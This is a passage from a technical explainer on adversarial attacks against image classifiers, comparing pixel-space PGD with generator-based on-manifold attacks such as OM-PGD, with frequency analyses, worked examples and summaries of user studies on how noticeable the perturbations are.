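Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on OM-ImageNet in the ordinary way. It correctly labelled 74.72 per cent of unaltered test pictures, but only 0.26 per cent after OM-PGD-50 and none after PGD-50.

### Why the image changes smoothly

The generator limits the changes that the attack can make to the image and determines which parts of the classifier's gradient reach the latent code.

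A slight rise in one coordinate of the code moves the image in one of the generator's tangent directions. The change is a pattern, which might brighten the background or lengthen a dog's ears. The patterns pⱼ, one for each coordinate j, form the columns of the generator's Jacobian J, a table with a row for every pixel value and a column for every latent coordinate. For a small λ,

G(w + λ) ≈ G(w) + Jλ = G(w) + λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …

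The image therefore changes by a mix of patterns that the generator can produce. If those patterns are smooth, any modest mix of them is also smooth, and the attack can't change a single pixel alone unless some combination of the patterns does so.

Now let g be the pixel gradient that ordinary PGD would use. In the linear approximation, the loss rises by the dot product of g with the change to the image, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For the change Jλ, this is

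g · (Jλ) = (Jᵀg) · λ,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The latent gradient is therefore Jᵀg, and its entry for coordinate j is the dot product pⱼ · g.

If a pattern brightens a large area, this dot product adds up the entries of g over that area. Fine noise in g has positive and negative entries side by side, so most of it cancels. Only the parts of the gradient that resemble the generator's patterns have much influence on λ.

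Peng and colleagues describe the same process as a filter. They found the original pixel gradients very noisy, and argued that the generator removes the noise that points off its manifold. They studied a different kind of attack, which uses a generator to reconstruct a classifier's training faces, but the calculation is the same. A latent step along the raw gradient changes the image in proportion to JJᵀg, which lies entirely in the generator's tangent directions. OM-PGD takes the sign first, so from λ = 0, a step of size η changes the image by about ηJ sign(Jᵀg). This change is still a mix of the same patterns, though it is no longer a projection of the gradient.

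Nobody needs to write out J to run the attack. For a W+ code and a 256 × 256 colour picture it would have about 1.4 billion entries. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, use the identity

Jᵀy = ∇_w(G(w) · y),

which holds for any fixed list y of pixel values. Ordinary backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, gives the right-hand side directly. With y = g, this is the second half of step 4.

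The result is smooth because the code has fewer coordinates than the image has pixels and because the patterns spread over many pixels. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth result for every generator. If a generator simply copied its code into the pixels, each pattern would be a single pixel, J would leave g unchanged, and OM-PGD would be identical to PGD. A normalizing flow's code has as many coordinates as the image, so its patterns can combine into any small perturbation, including noise.

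StyleGAN meets both conditions, since each scale and shift applies to a whole feature map. Its patterns can still contain fine detail, because changing the strength of a map that represents fur alters the texture wherever fur appears. The formula holds only for small changes. Larger changes to the code also change the patterns, so OM-PGD, like PGD, recomputes the gradient at every step.

A generator may not remove all the noise by itself. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) perturb codes in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. They argue that small latent changes decode into smooth variations in the image, but they found that fine-grained artefacts could build up in the code over many steps, so they blur the latent perturbation slightly every 10 steps. Their codes are grids with a separate set of numbers for each small region of the picture, which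 gives the attack more control over individual positions than StyleGAN's codes do.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels in a row and its generator has two latent coordinates. Raising the first coordinate adds the pattern a = (1, 1, 1, 1), which brightens the whole image. Raising the second adds b = (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5), which darkens the left and brightens the right. At the current image, the classifier's pixel gradient is g = (0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.9), whose entries alternate in sign.

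One PGD step moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient. The image changes by ε(1, −1, 1, −1), and the loss rises by ε(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 3.3ε.

OM-PGD first computes the two entries of the latent gradient:

a · g = 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.1

b · g = −1.35 + 0.4 + 0.35 − 1.35 = −1.95

Both derivatives are negative, so a step of size η lowers both coordinates by η. The image changes by −η(a + b) = η(0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5), a ramp that gets steadily darker from left to right. The loss rises by η(0.1 + 1.95) = 2.05η.

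Both attacks use the same classifier and its gradient. However, any mix of a and b changes by the same amount from each pixel to the next, so this generator can't produce an alternating pattern. The closest it can come to PGD's perturbation is the ramp ε(0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6), which accounts for only a fifth of that perturbation's squared length.

In this example, the sign step moves the first coordinate as far as the second, even though the first has a gradient of only −0.1 and so barely affects the loss. This darkens every pixel by η but adds only 0.1η to the loss. OM-PGD can therefore change visible features of an image that contribute little to the classifier's mistake, just as PGD can exaggerate unimportant detail in the pixels.

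### Why ε and η are not comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude from 3.3ε and 2.05η that the pixel attack is about 60 per cent stronger. ε is a change in brightness, while η is a change in a coordinate whose effect depends on the generator. The two attacks also change the image by different amounts when ε and η are equal:

| | PGD | OM-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the four pixels | ε(1, −1, 1, −1) | η(0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5) |
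| Rise in loss | 3.3ε | 2.05η |
| Largest change to a pixel | ε | 2.5η |
| L2 length of the change | 2ε | 3η |

How the latent attack compares with PGD depends on which measure of the image change is held equal. If both attacks may change a pixel by at most ε, then η has to be 0.4ε, and the latent attack raises the loss by 0.82ε, a quarter as much as PGD. If the two changes have the same L2 length instead, the latent attack raises the loss by about 1.37ε, or 41 per cent as much as PGD.

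The scale of the code is also arbitrary. Suppose the four-pixel generator's patterns are doubled to 2a and 2b. The generator can still produce the same images, but a step of size η now changes the image twice as much and raises the loss by 4.1η. The effect of a given η therefore depends on the generator. For the same reason, Stutz and colleagues' η of 0.3 doesn't make their attack 15 times as strong as that of Lin and colleagues, who use an η of 0.02.

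Even within one generator, equal latent steps can have unequal effects. Karras and colleagues measured this with perceptual path length, a score based on how much the image changes, as measured by LPIPS, when the latent code moves slightly. In the original StyleGAN, which Lin and colleagues use, the score was 212 for a face generator and 1,485 for a car generator. Scores also varied widely among individual images from a cat generator. Karras and colleagues suggest that training squeezes poor images into small regions of latent space where the picture changes rapidly. They added a training term that encourages equal steps to produce equal changes. With this term and other improvements, StyleGAN2 scored 145 for faces and 416 for cars.

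Shaar and colleagues point out that clipping a latent code does not correspond in any principled way to an L∞ limit on pixels. Their attack instead decodes the image after each step, measures how far each pixel value has moved from the original, and adds a penalty for any movement beyond 16/255. This gives the latent attack a budget in the same units as ε, although the penalty discourages larger changes without ruling them out.

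The perturbations in Lin and colleagues' two attacks aren't measured in a common unit, so the classifier's accuracies after PGD-50 and OM-PGD-50 can't show which kind lowers accuracy more for the same amount of change to the image. That comparison requires measuring how much each attack changes the finished image.

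## What the two kinds of perturbation look like

To see how an attack changed an image, researchers subtract each pixel value in the original from the matching value in the attacked version. Each value in the resulting difference image is an increase or decrease in brightness, and zero means no change.

### Reading a difference image

With ε = 4/255, a raw difference image would look blank, so researchers magnify it. One method shows unchanged pixels as mid-grey, increases as lighter and decreases as darker, and scales the differences so that the largest becomes white or black. If the largest change is four intensity levels, this multiplies every difference by about 32. Another method shows only the size of each change, with black for no change.

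Stretching hides the size of the changes. Noise of one step and noise of 40 steps look the same once each is stretched to fill the scale, so a pixel attack and a latent attack can appear equally strong even when one changed the image far more.

A picture that shows only the size of each change can hide the noise's grain. If PGD changed every value by either +4/255 or −4/255, all the changes would have the same size, and the picture would be one flat shade no matter how finely the signs alternated.

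Small movements also look odd in a difference image. A one-pixel sideways shift is hard to notice in the photograph, but it produces thin, bright lines along sharp outlines in the difference image and almost nothing elsewhere.

### The published comparisons

Lin and colleagues showed difference images for five classifiers trained in different ways, with brighter colours for larger changes. PGD's high-frequency noise was stronger against the classifiers trained on pixel perturbations. OM-PGD's changes to the meaningful regions were stronger against those trained on latent perturbations. Because ε was 4/255 throughout, a brighter PGD image means that more values came close to that limit. They judged the images by eye and printed only a few.

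Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, whose latent changes are easy to interpret. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts, as 28 × 28 pixel images. For each letter in each font, they sampled 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scaling and rotation (up to a quarter turn either way), which gives 1.12 million images. A short program draws each image from its letter, its font and six transformation numbers. The program therefore defines the true manifold, and an attack can compute gradients with respect to the six numbers.

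On FONTS, the latent attack produced a slightly transformed version of the same letter. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the program with generators trained on the images, the changes became less pronounced and often affected the letter's boldness or details.

No such program exists for EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, so there they used only learned generators. The 8 that lost its tail comes from this dataset. In the difference image, the missing tail appears as a connected patch in the shape of the old stroke, whereas the pixel attack left specks all over the frame.

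The pixel attack's limit was ε = 0.3, or about 77 steps out of 255, which is 19 times the limit that Lin and colleagues used. The attack stopped as soon as the label changed, though, and Stutz and colleagues describe both kinds of example as perceptually close to the original. They found that the difference image was the best way to tell the two apart. They stretched most of the difference images to fill the scale, which hides the fact, mentioned in their text, that the noise usually changed the image less than removing a tail or a collar did.

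The conference slides for *Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) show PGD and OM-PGD examples at budgets of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. ε = 0.3 and η = 0.3 are not comparable, although the layout suggests they are, because ε limits changes to pixels and η limits changes in latent space. The SVHN slide also has an unexplained label, "Invalid OM-PGD", which may refer to latent changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

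### Measuring grain

"Grainy" and "smooth" can be turned into numbers. The simplest measure compares each entry of a perturbation with its neighbour to the right:

R = mean of (δᵢ − δᵢ₊₁)² / mean of δᵢ².

R is 0 if every pixel changes by the same amount, and 4 if neighbours always change by equal amounts in opposite directions. Independent random noise scores 2. Some perturbations from earlier examples fall in between:

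| Perturbation | R |
|---|---|
| Same change to every pixel | 0 |
| Each 16 × 16 block moved up or down at random | about 0.12 |
| OM-PGD in the four-pixel example | 0.44 |
| Independent random noise | 2 |
| A sharp vertical edge shifted sideways by one pixel | about 2 |
| PGD in the four-pixel example | 4 |

The shifted edge has as high an R as random noise because its difference image is a line one pixel wide. The same line has an R of 0 when measured downwards instead of sideways. A latent attack that moves an outline can therefore have a high R without adding any noise, so R is best read alongside the picture.

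Published studies mostly use the power spectrum, which contains more detail. Any perturbation is a sum of striped wave patterns, some broad and some fine. The spectrum gives the energy of each wave, meaning its contribution to the perturbation's squared L2 length. A wave that goes through f cycles per pixel from left to right has

R = 2 − 2 cos(2πf),

so one that repeats every 32 pixels scores 0.04 and one that repeats every 2 pixels scores 4. The R of a whole perturbation is roughly the average of these scores, weighted by energy.

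In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every image in a test set and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Against an ordinarily trained classifier, the perturbations' energy was spread evenly over all frequencies, as in random noise. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so an even spread looks grainy by comparison.

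An even spread also puts most of the energy into fine patterns, because there are more of them. Yin and colleagues measured the high-frequency share of blur, fog and other common corruptions with a filter that keeps 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 frequencies in a 32 × 32 image. With this filter, a perturbation with an even spectrum would have a high-frequency share of 71 per cent.

### What determines the frequencies

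Yin and colleagues then attacked an adversarially trained classifier in the same way. This time the perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. Two later studies using 20-step PGD found the same result: *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which averaged over 2,000 test images. The same algorithm can produce fine or coarse patterns, depending on the classifier.

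The perturbation frequencies that most affect a classifier's output also depend on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured them using PGD in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were most sensitive to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted that sensitivity to lower ones. ImageNet classifiers were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated that sensitivity further.

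A second experiment by the same group suggests why. They trained classifiers on images after randomly deleting 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 35 per cent on ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers evidently depend much more on coarse patterns, so an attack can exploit more at low frequencies.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) gives the most direct evidence that the data are responsible. It reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with their frequencies "flipped", so that information normally found in coarse patterns appears in fine ones. During adversarial training on the flipped images, the PGD perturbations stayed at high frequencies and had hardly any energy at low ones. The attack had an L2 limit, so sign steps can't account for the result.

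*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that perturbations closely match the frequencies to which the attacked classifier is most sensitive. When training pushed that sensitivity into the middle range, the PGD perturbations moved there too. The paper places the peak for ordinary ImageNet classifiers at medium and high frequencies, somewhat higher than Maiya and colleagues do. The two studies use different transforms and measure different quantities, so the disagreement may partly come from where each sets the upper limit of "low" frequencies.

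These measurements don't fit well with the pictures from Lin and colleagues, who saw stronger high-frequency noise in perturbations made against their adversarially trained classifiers. The sign step may explain part of the mismatch. Maiya and colleagues point out that it moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. For example, the sign of a smooth sine wave is a square wave with abrupt jumps, and 19 per cent of the square wave's energy lies at frequencies above that of the sine wave. A perturbation can therefore be mostly low-frequency and still look speckled, particularly when magnified.

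All of these spectra come from pixel attacks. The claim that OM-PGD's changes are smooth is based on the generator's patterns and on published pictures, so comparable spectra for latent perturbations would be a useful check.

### Pixel attacks that are smooth by design

An attacker who wants a smooth pixel perturbation can simply require one. Maiya and colleagues did this with DCT-PGD, named after the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into wave patterns much as the power spectrum does. At each step, the attack

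1. computes the pixel gradient;
2. transforms it into frequencies;
3. sets every frequency outside a chosen band to zero;
4. transforms the result back into pixels and takes a step.

The perturbation stays entirely within the band under an L2 limit, but under an L∞ limit the sign step puts some energy outside it. Maiya and colleagues report that people can't see the low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet and similar datasets, contrary to an earlier claim that such changes are always visible.

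Smooth perturbations are less effective when the classifier is more sensitive to fine patterns. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* cites earlier work in which low-frequency attacks had difficulty fooling ordinary ImageNet classifiers but still worked on adversarially trained ones in some settings. On CIFAR-10, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* filtered PGD perturbations after the attack instead of limiting the attack to certain frequencies, and found that the low-frequency and high-frequency parts each did significant damage on their own. So although the grain may be the most obvious part of a PGD perturbation, it may not be the only harmful part.

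Other attacks change colour or texture without limiting each pixel to a small change. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes one of each. The colour attack, cAdv, recolours areas of a photograph, and its changes are low-frequency and locally smooth. The texture attack, tAdv, makes mostly high-frequency changes, but these follow a visible structure and so need not look like random noise.

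### Perceptually aligned gradients

An ordinary classifier's pixel gradient looks like static, but an adversarially trained classifier's gradient often highlights features that a person would associate with the object. Gradients like this are called perceptually aligned. Following one towards a chosen class for long enough can produce a crude image of that class, so a pixel attack with a large budget on such a classifier can add features of another class without a generator.

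Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this through off-manifold robustness, meaning that a classifier responds less to noise pointing off the data manifold than to noise along it. The gradient g of one of the classifier's outputs has a part g_on tangent to the manifold and a part g_off perpendicular to it.

Suppose someone adds slight random noise to the image, with variance σ² in each coordinate. In the linear approximation, the mean squared change in the output is σ²‖g‖². If only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, the figure is σ²‖g_off‖². The ratio of the two is

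‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

A classifier's relative sensitivity to off-manifold noise equals the share of its gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A classifier that ignores off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient that lies along the manifold, where changes to an image look realistic. Srinivas and colleagues prove the equivalence for very small noise. For larger noise, the curvature of the manifold also matters.

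It is less obvious why robust training should produce this property, since it penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues consider a method that adds a penalty λ‖g‖² to the training loss, which splits into

λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖².

The training pictures lie on the manifold, so the classifier needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart. It can become insensitive in the other directions without doing worse on those pictures, so the second term is easier to reduce. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a rigorous explanation.

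Their experiments support it. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several robust training methods, each at many strengths, and estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder. With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

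Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with directions from a diffusion model that make an image more probable. The two were most similar, as measured by LPIPS, at intermediate levels of robustness. Excessively robust classifiers were less accurate and their gradients resembled the diffusion model's directions less, so the claim that robust classifiers have meaningful gradients is true only over a range of robustness.

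The theory also predicts that the gradient will leave out some on-manifold changes. For example, backgrounds vary along the data manifold, but an optimal classifier of cats and dogs would ignore them if they were unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues tested this by adding a letter "A", unrelated to the digit's class, to images of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for the adversarially trained classifier.

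Yin and colleagues had suggested instead that these gradients look meaningful because adversarial training biases them towards low frequencies. The flipped CIFAR-10 experiment counts against this as a general account. If the preference for coarse patterns were built in, it should have survived the flip, but the perturbations moved to the fine patterns, where the information now was, as we would expect if robust training ties the gradient to the data. The two explanations make similar predictions on ordinary photographs, because most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies.

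### What grain reveals about an attack

Fine, even speckle in a difference image is good evidence that somebody perturbed the pixels directly, and it fits a sign-based attack on an ordinarily trained classifier particularly well. The evidence is much weaker without the original image, because photographs taken in dim light also have grain.

A smooth difference image is harder to interpret because it could come from OM-PGD, from DCT-PGD restricted to low frequencies, or from PGD against an adversarially trained classifier. Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of a perturbation depend on how the attacker constructs it, and that overlooking this has led to many false claims about detecting attacks. Similarly, they note that an attacker can respond to JPEG compression, which several groups proposed as a defence because it removes fine detail, by searching for errors at lower frequencies.

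How grainy a perturbation looks doesn't tell us how far it moves an image from the manifold either. A soft purple blotch across a dog's face is smooth, but no realistic photograph contains it. Changing the dog's fur slightly can alter thousands of fine details and still leave the image realistic.

### How noticeable the changes are

In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called an ImageNet picture and its attacked copy different in 7 per cent of pairs when the pixel attack had an L∞ limit of 2/255, 11 per cent at 4/255 and 39 per cent at 8/255. Visibility also depends on the classifier, because a robust one is harder to fool. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that attacks leave visible artefacts when they have to succeed reliably against robust networks.

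Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six attacks that have no small pixel limit, and collected ratings from 346 people. Each person saw 50 real and 50 attacked images in random order, without the originals for comparison, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and attacked images were within 0.2 of each other. None came close:

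| Attack | What it changes | Real images | Attacked images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | samples a new version with a generative model | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | latent code of a diffusion model | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | hue and saturation | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | latent code of a diffusion model | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | colours of selected areas | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
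| Natural Color Fool | colours of image segments | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

DiffAttack and ACA are the attacks in this group most similar to OM-PGD, and neither leaves the speckle that PGD does. DiffAttack often produced unnaturally smooth textures or damaged written text. ACA in effect produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, with the main object in an abstract style. Evidently, a latent attack can avoid noise and still produce an image that people recognise as altered.

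These results don't show that latent attacks are more noticeable than PGD, because Fazlija and colleagues did not test PGD. They also had people judge the altered image alone, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues showed it beside the original. Without the original, a viewer can't see that a dog's ear has moved and can only judge whether it looks wrong. This should favour latent attacks, which can change the ear and keep the image realistic, but the diffusion attacks still failed to go unnoticed.

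The choice of classifier probably made the attacks more visible. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 that had been adversarially trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, and they suggest that fooling it may require more obtrusive changes. This could help explain why two user studies got such different results for cAdv. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, participants preferred cAdv images to the alternative about half the time, which the paper took as a sign that they couldn't see the changes. Fazlija and colleagues' participants gave cAdv images an average rating of −1.67, close to "definitely modified".

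## Which high-level features a latent perturbation changes

According to Lin and colleagues, OM-PGD changes the parts of a picture that carry its meaning, but they did not measure any particular feature. Their difference images don't show whether the attack turned a dog's head, changed its coat or did both. Attacks restricted to one part of a generator, or to one named feature, show more specifically what changed.

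### Two meanings of "style" and "direction"

In StyleGAN, a "style" is the set of scales and shifts that one layer applies to its feature maps. Karras and colleagues borrowed the word from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another, because the two techniques use similar networks. StyleGAN's styles control shape as well as the colour and texture that the word usually refers to, so a "style-based" attack on a picture of a bedroom can change the viewpoint and leave the colours alone.

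A direction in latent space is a list of numbers that specifies how far each latent coordinate moves relative to the others. Moving along one direction might turn a car to the left, and moving along another might change its color. "Direction" can also mean the way an object faces, but "orientation" is a clearer word for that.

### What each StyleGAN layer controls

Karras and colleagues generated two faces from different codes, then made new faces by using the second code in some layers and the first code in the rest. They looked at which features came from which face, and they also describe the result for bedrooms. The table applies their division of the layers to a 14-layer generator like the one Lin and colleagues used.

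| Layers | Resolution | Numbers in the W+ code | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 and 8 | 2,048 | pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses | camera viewpoint |
| 5–8 | 16 and 32 | 2,048 | smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed | choice of furniture |
| 9–14 | 64 to 256 | 3,072 | colour scheme and fine texture | colours and details of materials |

The resolutions help explain this division. Each position on a 4 × 4 grid corresponds to a 64 × 64 pixel block in the final image, so strengthening a feature map there affects what later layers generate across large areas. By the last layers, the outlines are already set and little processing remains, so scaling a feature map can tint the image but can hardly rotate the object.

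Training sharpens this division. For 90 per cent of the images StyleGAN generated in training, it switched from one random code to another partway through the layers, so the network could not learn to depend on neighbouring layers receiving matching codes. Each layer also resets the mean and spread of its feature maps before applying its own style, which overrides the scales and shifts set by the previous layer.

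StyleGAN's random noise mostly affects details rather than high-level features such as pose. It changes the fabrics in pictures of bedrooms, for example, and the headlamps and backgrounds in pictures of cars. The noise at each position is independent of the noise elsewhere, so using it to set the pose would make different parts of the picture inconsistent. The separation isn't perfect, because the noise also moved the paws in pictures of cats.

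The division may be less clear in Lin and colleagues' generator, which produces images from ten broad classes, than in a generator that produces only faces or only bedrooms.

### Attacking the styles or the noise

In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used StyleGAN's layers to control an attack. They perturbed either the noise or the styles (the scales and shifts themselves), following the sign of the gradient as OM-PGD does. They did not limit the total change, but stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong label.

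They attacked a classifier that sorts LSUN photographs into ten kinds of scene, an ImageNet classifier (on cars and cats), and a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They split the generator's 18 layers into three groups of six. Altering the first six changed high-level features, and altering later layers changed finer ones. Changing the styles recoloured scenes, altered poses, and added or removed objects. Changing the noise had much subtler effects. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, a follow-up by Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), shows that altering layers 12 to 18 mainly changes colour.

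The noise attack needed fewer steps:

| Target | Steps with noise | Steps with styles |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, any wrong label | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| LSUN, a wrong label picked at random | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Faces | 6.2 | 7.3 |

This doesn't prove that classifiers are weaker against fine detail, because each noise step was 25 to 50 times as large as a style step and the two have different units. The noise also gives an attacker much more freedom. In a 256 × 256 generator, the noise grids hold 174,752 numbers, almost as many as the 196,608 pixel values, so a noise attack is closer to a pixel attack than you might expect from its name.

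Poursaeed and colleagues had three workers label each of 4,800 adversarial LSUN images, half noise-based and half style-based. The majority chose the correct class for 99.7 per cent of the noise-based images and 98.7 per cent of the style-based ones. Other workers, asked whether pictures were real or generated, called 74.7 per cent of unaltered StyleGAN images real, compared with 74.3 per cent after a noise attack and 70.8 per cent after a style attack. The coarser changes evidently made the images look slightly less realistic. These images are mild cases because the attack stopped at the classifier's first mistake, whereas OM-PGD-50 always takes all 50 steps.

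The style changes transferred better to another classifier than the noise changes did. Poursaeed and colleagues used 800 of the images to test a ResNet50 with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel perturbations. Its accuracy was 63.1 per cent on unaltered images, 37.8 per cent on noise-based examples and 21.7 per cent on style-based ones. This classifier adds random noise to many copies of each input and takes a vote over the results. The added noise probably obscures fine changes more than coarse ones, which could explain why the style changes reduced accuracy more.

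### Coarse and fine features

In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) measured how the classifier affects which features are worth attacking. They used BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of ImageNet classes. They left its latent code mostly unchanged and perturbed the generator's activations in the first six layers, the middle six, the last six or all layers.

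Each test started with a generated picture and a wrong label chosen at random. The search for a perturbation measured each neuron's change relative to its usual variation, and raised the limit on the total change slightly at each step until the classifier gave the chosen label. Five people then voted on whether the perturbed picture still showed its original class.

In one example, a latent perturbation made the classifier label a picture of a volcano as "goldfish". The coarse changes darkened the sky, added erupting lava and put rocks in the foreground. The finer changes adjusted the texture of trees, rocks and cloud.

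The average size of perturbation needed was:

| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet50 trained on L2 pixel perturbations | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet50 trained on L∞ pixel perturbations | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

The figures can be compared down each column but not across the rows, because the layers differ in size and in their effect on the image. Fooling the pixel-trained classifiers took perturbations 14 to 19 times as large as fooling the ordinary ResNet50 in the last six layers, but only about a third as large in the first six.

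Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers depend mostly on fine texture. Training on pixel noise teaches a classifier to ignore that texture and depend on coarser features, some of which are also unreliable. This would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that PGD perturbations shift to lower frequencies after adversarial training.

The averages are larger than the smallest possible perturbations. An attack that may alter all layers could alter only the middle six, so it should never need a larger change than an attack limited to those six. Yet three of the four classifiers have a higher average for all layers than for the middle six. The search evidently misses smaller solutions, sometimes by a factor of about 1.7, so small differences in the table may mean nothing. These misses are less likely to explain the large differences in the first and last columns.

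On handwritten digits, pixel training made no difference to coarse perturbations. Dunn and colleagues think such small, simple images have too few coarse features for the effect to appear.

### Attacks on named attributes

An attack can also start from a list of named features. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used face-editing networks with a numerical control for each attribute, such as age or glasses. Most of its attacks used Fader Networks, which encode a face separately from its attributes and rebuild it with new attribute values. These attacks kept the face's encoding fixed and used gradients to change only the attribute values.

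The target was a classifier that labelled faces as male or female with 99.7 per cent accuracy. Joshi and colleagues ran each attack on 500 test pictures, and compared it with trying ten random settings and keeping the worst:

| Attributes the attack could change | Accuracy after the attack (%) | Accuracy with ten random settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52 | 89 |
| Age | 35 | 96 |
| Nose shape | 14 | 90 |
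| Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3 | 89 |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1 | 81 |
| Glasses, age, smile | 3 | 87 |
| Glasses, age, nose shape (three networks in a row) | 18 | 55.6 |
| Five attributes with AttGAN, another face editor | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| The same five plus eyebrows, with AttGAN | 39.4 | 40.4 |

Random changes of age serve as a control. They left accuracy at 96 per cent, so neither rebuilding the face nor changing its apparent age was enough to confuse the classifier, and the attack had to find particular values.

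The attack usually worked better when it could change more attributes. Joshi and colleagues write in one sentence that attacks on a single attribute are stronger, but their results contradict this. However, an attack through three networks in sequence did worse than an attack on nose shape alone, although it could have left the other two attributes unchanged. With AttGAN and five attributes, ten random guesses did much better than the gradient search. Joshi and colleagues credit the eyebrows with a drop of about 30 points in accuracy, but part of that drop may have occurred only because the second search got stuck less often.

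They also report that their best attribute attack beat PGD, which left accuracy at 26.2 per cent. They set PGD's limit to ε = 1.74 to match the attribute attack's largest pixel change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit has no effect, and if they run from −1 to 1, it allows a change of 87 per cent of the range. A well-tuned PGD attack with a limit this large should bring accuracy close to zero, as a different pixel attack in the same comparison did. The result therefore reflects how they ran PGD more than the strength of attribute changes.

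### Changing the generator instead of the code

A fixed generator may be unable to draw some changes, such as a mantis with one eye missing. Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, got around this by adjusting the generator's weights. They used StyleGAN-XL, a larger StyleGAN trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attack works as follows:

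1. Invert the photograph to find a code that roughly reproduces it.
2. Freeze this code.
3. Adjust the generator's weights to reproduce the photograph more closely, make the classifier choose a random wrong class, and satisfy the network that StyleGAN-XL trained against to tell real images from generated ones.
4. Stop when the image has moved a set distance from the photograph, measured by a mix of LPIPS and pixel differences.

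The attack removed a mantis's eye, the lettering on an airship and, in another picture, some ropes. It also changed the colour of a crab's tail and turned one type of racing car into another. With a larger distance limit, it removed a butterfly's antennae. None of these is a style change in the everyday sense, and a list of named attributes would probably not include them. But because the generator's weights have changed, the images may not lie on the original generator's manifold.

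Christensen and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 and a vision transformer using the same photographs. Several pictures changed in similar ways for both, but changes to texture and spatial layout were more common in attacks on the transformer. They judged this by eye from eight pictures, so it is only suggestive.

The attack was much weaker than PGD. It reduced one robust ResNet50's accuracy from 77.1 to 57.7 per cent, while PGD reduced it to 2.4 per cent. In a study with 25 people and 40 pictures, participants gave the correct label to 90 per cent of the attacked images and 95 per cent of the real ones. When Christensen and colleagues ran Lin and colleagues' latent attack on StyleGAN-XL, people labelled only 12.5 per cent of the attacked images correctly, so this attack often changed the object itself.

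### Diffusion-based attacks

Christensen and colleagues also tried their method with a diffusion model in place of StyleGAN-XL, and people labelled 85 per cent of the resulting images correctly.

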